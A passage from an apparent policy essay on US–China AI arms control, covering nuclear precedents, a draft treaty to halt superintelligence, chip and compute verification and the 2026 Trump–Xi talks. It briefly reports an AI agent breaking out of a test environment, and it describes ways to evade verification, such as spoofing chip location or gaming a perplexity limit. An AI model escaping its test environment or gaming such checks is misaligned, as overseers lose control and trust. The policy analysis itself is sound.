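If λ is 10 per cent, k is 0.5, S is 5 and G is 20, the monitoring country needs a 22 per cent chance of detecting secret work in each period. If G doubles to 40, it needs a 67 per cent chance. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much more monitoring an agreement needs when successful cheating would bring a larger gain.

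Inspections also must not reveal so much that the monitoring country would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the agreement. If any inspections with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would reveal that much, an agreement is possible in the first example but not in the second.

In Gan's model, monitoring uses up resources. Coe and Vaynman think it takes few resources compared with weapons or war, and focus on the secrets that inspectors might learn. Inspections that took fewer resources would therefore not reduce the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

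Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an example of a very unequal balance of power. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the inspections that might have proved this. Inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

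### How parity changes the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman do not discuss parity directly, but their theory suggests that it can help countries reach arms agreements. A weaker country has more to fear if inspectors reveal the location of its weapons, because the stronger one may be able to destroy them. In 1946, the United States could have used inspections to learn which Soviet facilities to bomb. By 1972, the Soviet Union could have retaliated against an attack on its silos with the weapons that survived, so knowing where the silos were was less useful to the United States.

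Parity between large arsenals also reduces the gain from cheating. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few secret weapons matter less when a country already has many. In 1972, a few hidden launchers would have changed little. But this benefit comes from the size of the arsenals as much as from their equality. Two countries with no bombs would also be equal, yet either could gain a lot by secretly building a few.

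Near-parity can also make inspections more dangerous because a stolen design may change which rival is ahead. An American laboratory with a three-year lead might lose little by showing inspectors an old method, but one with a lead of a few months might reveal the technique that keeps it ahead. So although near-parity reduces the risk of revealing where facilities are, it increases the risk of revealing how the technology works.

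The talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe show that parity alone is not enough to produce an agreement. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related facility at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections of their own facilities either.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed inspections at only one production plant. A sensor there could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders also decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. They were roughly equal in both rounds, so the better inspection method and the Soviet leaders' lower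 estimate of the risk explain the agreement better than parity does.

### Bargaining from strength

Maurer argues instead that American leaders used arms control to gain an advantage. They tried to limit the weapons in which the Soviet Union was strong and kept competing where the United States had better technology.

Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that governments can pursue disarmament, stability and advantage in the same agreement. One of his examples is the 1972 treaty on missile defences, in which he says the Nixon administration combined such aims. In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union was making rapid progress on these systems, while Congress refused to pay for a comparable American one. The treaty limited Soviet deployment to a level that Congress would support for the United States, which continued its research.

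The INF Treaty gives the leverage argument better support. NATO answered new Soviet missiles by deploying its own while offering to negotiate, and the final treaty removed land-based missiles on both sides. It did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was stronger. Maurer also thinks a new generation of American missiles helped persuade the Soviet Union to sign the START I treaty in 1991. That treaty required the Soviet Union to dismantle half of its heaviest missiles, a type the United States did not have.

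But Maurer also says that the early American proposals failed because they so obviously protected American superiority, and that parity later made progress easier, partly because leaders could present the terms as fair. In the 1980s, the United States gained its bargaining power from new weapons that threatened a rival of roughly equal strength. A comparable American strategy for AI would be to tighten chip controls while offering to relax them in exchange for a specific Chinese commitment.

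Maurer's advice also raises a problem for people who want the United States to extend its lead before negotiating. *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, from NPEC, an American research group on nuclear proliferation, summarises his rules, the first of which is that Washington should avoid limiting any technology in which it has a decisive advantage. If American leaders followed that rule, a wider lead in AI would make them less willing to limit frontier models, even if it made China more willing.

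### Where the comparison with AI fails

Software is much harder to count than silos. Coe and Vaynman similarly contrast warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian vessels, with cyber weapons. Data centres are more like warships, which is why many proposals for verifying compliance with an AI agreement start with chips and buildings.

Military and civilian uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) notes that almost all technology has both kinds of use, and that governments want to limit the weapons without losing the civilian benefits. Sullivan thinks the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, and international inspectors have long policed it. By contrast, a single AI model can serve both purposes. The failed interwar talks on aircraft are therefore a closer precedent for limits on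 AI models than the successful talks on battleships.

Private companies build frontier models, whereas governments controlled and paid for early nuclear technology. The American government could keep its 1972 promise by not building more silos, but to keep a promise about AI, it would have to restrain several competing companies. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to reveal fewer state secrets at civilian sites than at military ones, so private ownership might make inspections easier. This advantage would shrink if the armed forces used the same data centres.

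Sullivan adds that arms control dealt mainly with threats between states, while AI may also help terrorists or pursue aims its developers never intended. Those dangers give rivals a common interest even if one is far ahead. However, governments have no shared experience of an AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and experts disagree about how soon the worst risks could arise.

For parity, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is how much a small lead matters. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that nuclear weapons stop adding much strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack. This allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to accept unequal numbers in SALT I in 1972. AI has no obvious point at which further advances stop adding much value, and a country that is slightly ahead might use its models to speed up research and extend its lead. If so, near-equals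 in AI would have as much to fear from a secret advance as the United States and the Soviet Union had from a secret bomb in 1946. If the value of a lead levels off instead, SALT I becomes a better guide to AI agreements.

### Four cases do not make a rule

Other negotiations would suggest that parity matters less. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, many countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them while five countries kept theirs. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 although it was much weaker than the United States. By contrast, the US Senate never approved the SALT II treaty of 1979, even though the superpowers were roughly equal.

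*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They think a similar basis for an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make AI stable and how they would benefit from restraint. Parity between two countries is neither necessary nor sufficient for that shared understanding.

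Changes in domestic politics may matter too. In a 2026 book introduced in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make arms control possible. Stalin died between the Baruch Plan and the test ban, so the two negotiations differ in more than the balance of forces.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is in effect a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how leaders reasoned during the negotiations instead of relying on the outcome. The same caution applies to the Cold War as a whole. Parity arrived at about the same time as spy satellites, and after the Cuban missile crisis and years of negotiations between the two governments, so four cases are too few to separate the effect of parity from the effects of these other factors.

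## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence, and how it would be checked

The most detailed proposal for a verified limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. They expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The researchers therefore propose that the two countries lead a coalition that almost every other country would join.

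The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. The drafters acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead and that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

### What the treaty would ban

The main limits apply to the number of operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
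| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring required |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ on further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The draft treaty's general ban would start at 10²⁴ training operations, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ that South Korea's rules use as a reference point. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale. The limit is low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

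The treaty would let people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each, and governments could not recall those already published. The limit on further training would stop anyone from making existing models much more capable.

A developer planning a training run in the monitored range would have to show officials its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only approved training methods. Officials could make exceptions for work they considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

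**Chips.** Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them if necessary and register them. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making them.

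The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. The drafters cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission.

### Decisions and violations

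An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would run the agreement. It would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical staff. In an emergency, the head of that staff could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The two countries would have equal votes regardless of how many chips each owned.

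The draft treaty treats anyone who breaks the training limits as trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent. A government that discovered an illegal training run would have to halt and report it. Other countries could respond to a serious violation with diplomacy and sanctions, then take steps to disrupt the project. Having the chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

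This threat would work better against a small country than against the United States or China. Sanctions would put less pressure on either of them, and an attack on either could start a war. The Council would also have to approve challenge inspections, which allow one country to investigate its suspicions about another. Unless the inspection rules waived the consensus requirement, the United States and China could each block inspections of themselves. If either violated the treaty, the main penalty would probably be that the other resumed development.

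### Counting the chips

Checking compliance starts with establishing how many chips each country has. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simple method that governments could use immediately. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any chips.

Servers around the world could eventually check a chip's location by sending it messages and measuring how quickly it replied, which limits how far away it can be. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, they could send the replies from another device and make the chip appear to be somewhere else. The treaty's drafters think it would take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a government secretly trying to cheat.

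Finding undeclared chips is harder. The drafters' assumptions about chip speed make it possible to calculate how long a hidden cluster would need for a large training run:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Could governments find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps not |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably |
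| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Very likely |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the treaty's limit in less than two weeks, possibly undetected. A cluster of 16 chips would take two years, so the treaty would leave clusters that small unmonitored.

*Mechanisms to Verify* recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because developers can spread a training run over many sites. The supply chain is narrow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them. But China is building its own supply chain, and the United States would find it harder to check Huawei's records than China would to check TSMC's.

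### Checking what the chips do

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to establish whether anyone is using them to train a banned model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide this work into two tasks: confirming that declared training runs happened as described, and confirming that nobody used the same data centres for anything undeclared.

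To check a declared run, inspectors could repeat parts of it and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both countries trusted not to leak the code or data. They could also use devices that intercept the traffic between chips, or meters that show whether power use matches the declared work.

To rule out undeclared runs, a data centre's operator would account for its chips' time, and inspectors would check that the unexplained hours were too few for a prohibited run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 281,000 of them, or 3.9 per cent, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96 per cent. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.6 per cent. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations, 61 per cent would be enough for the larger data centre. A low limit therefore leaves a wider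 margin of safety but makes violations much harder to rule out. Unexplained hours would also add up from month to month.

Inspectors could avoid some of this accounting by limiting the connections between chips. In one design, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside world. The slow connection could carry text, so the chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a larger training run, which requires chips to exchange huge amounts of data.

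### Human sources

Large AI projects involve many people, any of whom might report a violation. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff and use their intelligence services. The proposal estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could question many of them. These methods would be especially important for enforcing the research ban, because researchers can develop ideas without using many chips.

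| Method | State of development in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspections and cameras | Available |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Available, but nobody knows how reliable they would be |
| Limits on connections between chips | Probably possible with small changes to existing equipment |
| Secure processors that monitor AI chips | One version might take less than two years to design and test |
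| Security features inside AI chips | Need research and possibly new chips |
| Re-running work in a trusted data centre | Needs research and a data centre that both countries trust |

Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually combine six largely independent ways to check compliance, three using technology and three relying on people, each of which might be enough by itself. If each of the three human methods had an independent one-in-three chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 70 per cent chance, more than twice the 32 per cent needed to deter a breakout in Gan's main example. But all three could fail together if a government kept its project secret from everyone except a few loyal staff.

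Baker and colleagues also designed their methods for larger projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times the draft treaty's limit. Their cautious optimism therefore applies better to a limit near today's frontier than to the draft's.

*Mechanisms to Verify* argues that physical access can often make up for missing technology, so an agreement might be possible even if governments needed one soon. But access also exposes trade secrets. METR, an American nonprofit, reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. An American company this cautious about what an American evaluator publishes would be more reluctant to admit Chinese inspectors,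 especially when Chinese companies are only months behind.

### When one country has most of the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify* describes a scenario in which the United States holds about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. Most of the monitoring takes place there, and China may receive benefits in return for its own restraint.

China would want closer inspection of the United States than the reverse, because if inspectors found the same share of each country's chips, the United States would have more left. Suppose the United States has 8 million H100s and China has 800,000. If inspectors find 98.5 per cent of each country's chips, as Plan A's designers think possible, the United States has 120,000 left and China has 12,000. Working together, the American chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in ten days, while the Chinese chips would need more than three months. In practice, both countries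 would have to scatter their hidden chips, which would slow the computation.

If the two countries had equal numbers of chips, the same rules would burden each about equally and expose each to the same risk. Neither could complain that it was doing more than its share, and each would have to accept whatever inspections it demanded of the other. But both could train a powerful model in secret, so each would need strong evidence that the other wasn't doing so. When one country has more chips, most of the danger comes from that country, and inspectors can focus there.

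However, an unequal balance would not make it easy to verify China's compliance. Inspectors could check the records of the suppliers that sell American companies most of their chips, but Kokotajlo warns that smuggling could leave China unable to prove it had declared all of its chips.

Other parts of the process depend less on the number of chips. The value of the secrets inspectors might see depends on how close the two countries' models are. Whistleblowers probably face greater danger in China than in the United States, whatever the balance in AI.

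*Mechanisms to Verify* adds that chip controls can make an agreement easier to check, because fewer governments have to take part when most chips are in a few countries. If the controls and good security preserved the American lead, Washington might not need an agreement, at least for a time, because it could control frontier development through its own laws. Near-parity in models removes that option, but the gap in chips still makes monitoring easier.

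### Fair terms for equal models and unequal chips

The United States and China now have similar models but very unequal chip supplies, which makes fair terms harder to define. The draft treaty would apply the same training limit to both countries, so the United States could no longer use its extra chips to train better models, and Washington could reasonably object that it was giving up its main advantage. But the United States could still use those chips to run existing models. With ten times as many chips, it could run about ten times as many copies as China, so Beijing could reasonably object that the treaty would preserve American superiority in everything except training.

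Limiting each country's chips in proportion to its current holdings would make China's disadvantage permanent, while setting the same limit for both would require a huge American concession. The draft treaty suggests a compromise. Sales of AI chips between members would normally be approved, so China could buy more chips for uses that inspectors had checked. The whole Council would have to agree to sales of chip-making equipment, so the United States could still block them.

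This would give China access to chips and give the United States assurance about how China used them, without helping China build an independent supply. The Council could also limit total chip production to prevent either country from preparing for a breakout. The two governments would still have to agree on how much of that production each could buy.

### Is compute still a good measure?

The draft treaty limits compute because inspectors can measure it. Its drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

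New figures from Anthropic show that training compute is becoming a weaker substitute for measuring capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reports that algorithmic progress has contributed most to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some very capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, although it expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

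backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The worry is that small, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, so the strongest may have used more.

The draft treaty would still ban any model that took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations to train. The greater problem is detection, because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s using Anthropic's methods could train one of these models in less than four months. The drafters think intelligence services could probably find a cluster of that size, but if better methods cut the computation needed to a tenth, 1,000 chips would be enough.

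Some improvements may help small clusters less than these figures suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods work best in large training runs. In a hypothetical example, a method makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but makes a run of 10²⁰ operations only 10 per cent more efficient.

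Compute also matters for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With a tenth of the research compute and the same amount of labour, a developer would progress at about 35 per cent of its original rate. A limit on total research compute could therefore slow progress even if the best models took little compute to train. Inspectors would have to tell research apart from other uses of compute, instead of judging each model's danger by the size of its training run.

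### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that such limits would help people keep control of their future. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew.

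OpenAI argues that shared rules would keep careful laboratories from falling behind. After an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September, the company paused training and testing of its strongest models, and it says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty.

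OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and better predictions give a lower score. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's scores a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he argues that the measure could provide a basis for shared safety standards.

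A limit of this kind could take effect quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). At the new rate, OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.05 below the current score in about four months, compared with more than two years at the old rate.

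### Anthropic's criticism of the yardstick

Kaplan offers to work with OpenAI on shared measures but thinks perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and carry out tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example, had roughly the same score for predicting text but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

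Kaplan also warns that a perplexity limit would be easy to get around and would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which creates its own safety problems. Developers could meanwhile look for better training methods and use them once the limit changed.

Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that they depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into pieces. An American and a Chinese model could therefore get different scores for reasons unrelated to their ability.

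Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could solve this by giving every company the same test. They are more worried about cheating. For example, a developer could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite and it would appear far less capable than the limit allows. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might have to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

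Larsen and colleagues also expect developers to accumulate better methods that they could not yet use. Someone could steal them, or a company that broke the rules could use the methods to advance very quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal as a first step, but would add limits on research into better training methods.

A capability limit would fit near-parity better than a compute limit in one respect. The leader would reach the capability limit first and have to wait while the follower caught up, so the United States would give up a six-month lead if China were six months behind, rather than three years if the gap were that large. But a capability limit would require more intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count chips without seeing how a model works, while a reliable test of its capabilities requires access to the model and perhaps to its training code. Near-parity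 makes a capability limit easier for the United States to accept, but it also makes both countries more reluctant to give inspectors that access.

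## The Trump–Xi meetings of 2026

Official talks between the American and Chinese governments have covered much smaller steps than the draft treaty. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meetings in Beijing in May 2026, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Over those months, estimates of China's lag in AI ranged from a few weeks to about eight months.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

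The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the talks' failure to mismatched expectations. The American delegation brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Publicly, however, the Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

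In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed on their sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article from May 2026, credits the Geneva talks with producing it. But Sullivan remembers the negotiation taking more than a year, so it must have begun before Geneva.

No second round of talks followed, and none reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), one person who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue recalls that the team took a "far more laissez-faire" view and did not seem very interested. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the talks lapsed because Washington lost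 interest, not because China refused to negotiate while it was behind in AI.

### Beijing in May, after Mythos

Washington's interest returned in April 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos Preview to a small group of institutions. The model exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks rushed to repair their systems. The Treasury Department, led by Scott Bessent, worked with the 11 largest American banks and planned to help smaller ones. American officials said that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had led to quiet discussions before the Beijing summit about an emergency channel for AI.

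Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first saw the claims about Mythos as American hype or as an excuse to restrict Chinese access. They then began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics systems exposed.

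Beijing was therefore alarmed that only Americans had the model's capability, while Washington feared that criminals or terrorists would get hold of it. Singer expected Chinese models to pose comparable risks soon. A larger American lead would have increased Beijing's fear and reduced Washington's, at least for a time.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments, but the two sides described it differently. Bessent told CNBC that they would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement of 19 May, published on gov.cn, calls on the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance. It does not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

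Bessent's aim conflicts with the way Chinese companies distribute their models. A serious protocol on non-state actors would have to restrict open-weight releases above some capability level, which would hurt China more than the United States, whose strongest models are closed.

Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks. In late July the governments were still planning them, and by then Moonshot had released Kimi K3.

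### Did the American lead bring China to the table?

Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He described the Chinese as "substantially behind us", though with a very advanced industry, and thought their position explained Beijing's interest in guardrails. Lawder reported that he also said he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead.

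Two months later, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators argued the opposite: that the Trump administration had called for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. A *Global Times* commentary of 26 July described American "panic" over Chinese open-weight models. It argued that Washington no longer expected to defeat China with a single blow and was trying to make its remaining advantage last as long as possible.

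The simplest version of the Chinese story, that K3 led to the talks, cannot be right, because Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, before K3 launched on 16 July. American officials had explored an emergency channel even earlier. The launch and the talks were easy to connect because news of the planned dialogue came on 21 July, five days after the launch, and K3 may have made the talks seem more urgent.

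The dates also weaken Bessent's explanation. China joined the Geneva talks in 2024. Zhao Hai, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called for a new official dialogue in January 2026, and former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in February. Neither was speaking for the government, but both spoke before Mythos showed how far ahead American developers were in cyber skills.

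Lee's account supports a narrower version of Bessent's claim. Chinese officials became more interested in rules about misuse when they saw a particular American model that could threaten China's networks. This gave the United States some leverage, but it came from a specific capability rather than the average gap on general tests.

Both explanations also suit the people who give them. An American official can more easily defend talks with a rival by presenting them as a product of American strength, and Chinese state media likewise benefit from presenting the Americans as anxious. Without records of the private discussions, these public statements are better evidence of how each government wanted the talks to look than of why it joined them.

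### What Chinese experts asked for

Several Chinese specialists published their views around the time of the Beijing summit. They do not speak for the government, but officials read their work, and their proposals are more detailed than anything in the official statements.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set three conditions for cooperation. It should be reciprocal, with both sides exchanging information on incidents and testing methods. It should be limited to dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and the use of AI in nuclear command. It should also be open to developing countries, not just the technological powers.

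Cai's condition of reciprocity conflicted with Bessent's plans. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. On the same day, Bessent said that the United States would put American best practices and values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world".

Cai also feared that Washington would cite safety to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. If Beijing shares this fear, the two governments will find it hard to agree on Bessent's goal of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, although both have reason to worry about terrorists.

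Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic. She recommended exchanges on how to evaluate models, exercises simulating AI emergencies, talks on terminology and a channel for communicating about incidents. One of her concerns was that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. This could happen whatever the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities, but it becomes more likely as both give capable AI agents more to do.

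Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. More nuclear powers, including Russia, could join it, and China and the United States could work out detailed rules for assessing risk. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree which uses were unacceptable.

American specialists agreed with much of this. Singer proposed starting with ways to test models for extreme risks. He noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own evaluations, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said had produced results similar to Anthropic's. Under Singer's proposal, neither side would reveal how it draws sensitive information out of models or share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. American developers would help officials decide what was safe to disclose.

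Chips were more contentious. Singer rejects any deal in which the United States eases export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The Fudan analysts see chips as the clearest test of each side's sincerity. At the time of the summit, Washington had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The Fudan analysts say Beijing objected to the conditions, under which the US government would take a share of the revenue and the chips would pass through the United States for testing, where someone might tamper with them.

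### Trading restraint before China catches up

China Books Review's essay *Before parity*, written a few weeks before the Beijing summit, proposed a bargain that did not involve chips. It assumed that the United States had a short time to shape the rules before China matched it. It cited a prediction by Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers would reproduce Mythos's abilities within six to twelve months. Counting from the April launch, that would be between October 2026 and April 2027, which includes scaling01's later estimates of late December and March.

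The essay recommends that the two presidents settle five points:

- The United States would restate its red lines against Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure and promise to refrain from such attacks itself.
- When a new model passed a defined level of capability, there would be a waiting period for others to strengthen their defences.
- China would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook the American ones.
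- Washington would deepen cooperation only if China's behaviour in cyberspace measurably improved.
- Both governments would declare an interest in keeping the most dangerous capabilities from non-state actors.

In return for Chinese restraint, the United States could let selected Chinese companies check their software with Mythos. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests and limit each company's use of the model.

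The waiting period is the most ambitious of these ideas. Anthropic had in effect imposed one on itself by giving Mythos to a few institutions first, so that they could fix their software. A formal rule would delay the wide release of a dangerous model but would not stop its developer from building it, using it internally or training a stronger one.

Near-parity makes China's half of the promise more valuable. If China were three years behind, its commitment to hold back a superior model would mean little, because it would not have one. If China is only months behind, it could publish a comparable open-weight model during an American waiting period, and defenders would lose whatever time remained. A short gap therefore makes a shared rule more useful than a voluntary American one. The essay's wording is too narrow, however, because it would require restraint from China only once a Chinese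 model had surpassed America's, and one that merely equalled it could do the same damage.

The offer of access to Mythos has practical problems too. Chinese banks or telecom companies would have to show their code to engineers from an American company, which might learn of weaknesses that American intelligence agencies could exploit. A government that worries about tampering with imported chips would probably also worry about this. The offer would lose its value once China had a similar model, so Washington could not withhold it as leverage for long.

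In the DigiChina discussion, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society made a related suggestion that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of AI. He did not make this conditional on changes in Chinese cyber policy, so the arrangement would be easier to start but would give the United States less in return.

The public accounts of the Beijing summit reflect only one of the essay's five points, the shared interest in non-state actors, and that point appears only in the American account.

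### Washington in September, after Kimi K3

Trump confirmed on 23 July that he and Xi would discuss AI again. He added, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win." If he believes this, he has a strong reason to reject limits on American developers, even while he talks to their main rival.

Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence at the end of a report on trade. The United States had relied on technical experts at Geneva, but economic officials led both delegations in New York. These officials had more political authority than the experts, but they would need specialists to work out how to compare tests of AI models.

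At the Washington summit later that week, Trump and Xi agreed to create a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents. The White House published its account of the agreement late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the main phrases, and *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Global Times, 2026) carries the Chinese release.

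| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI-related incidents" |

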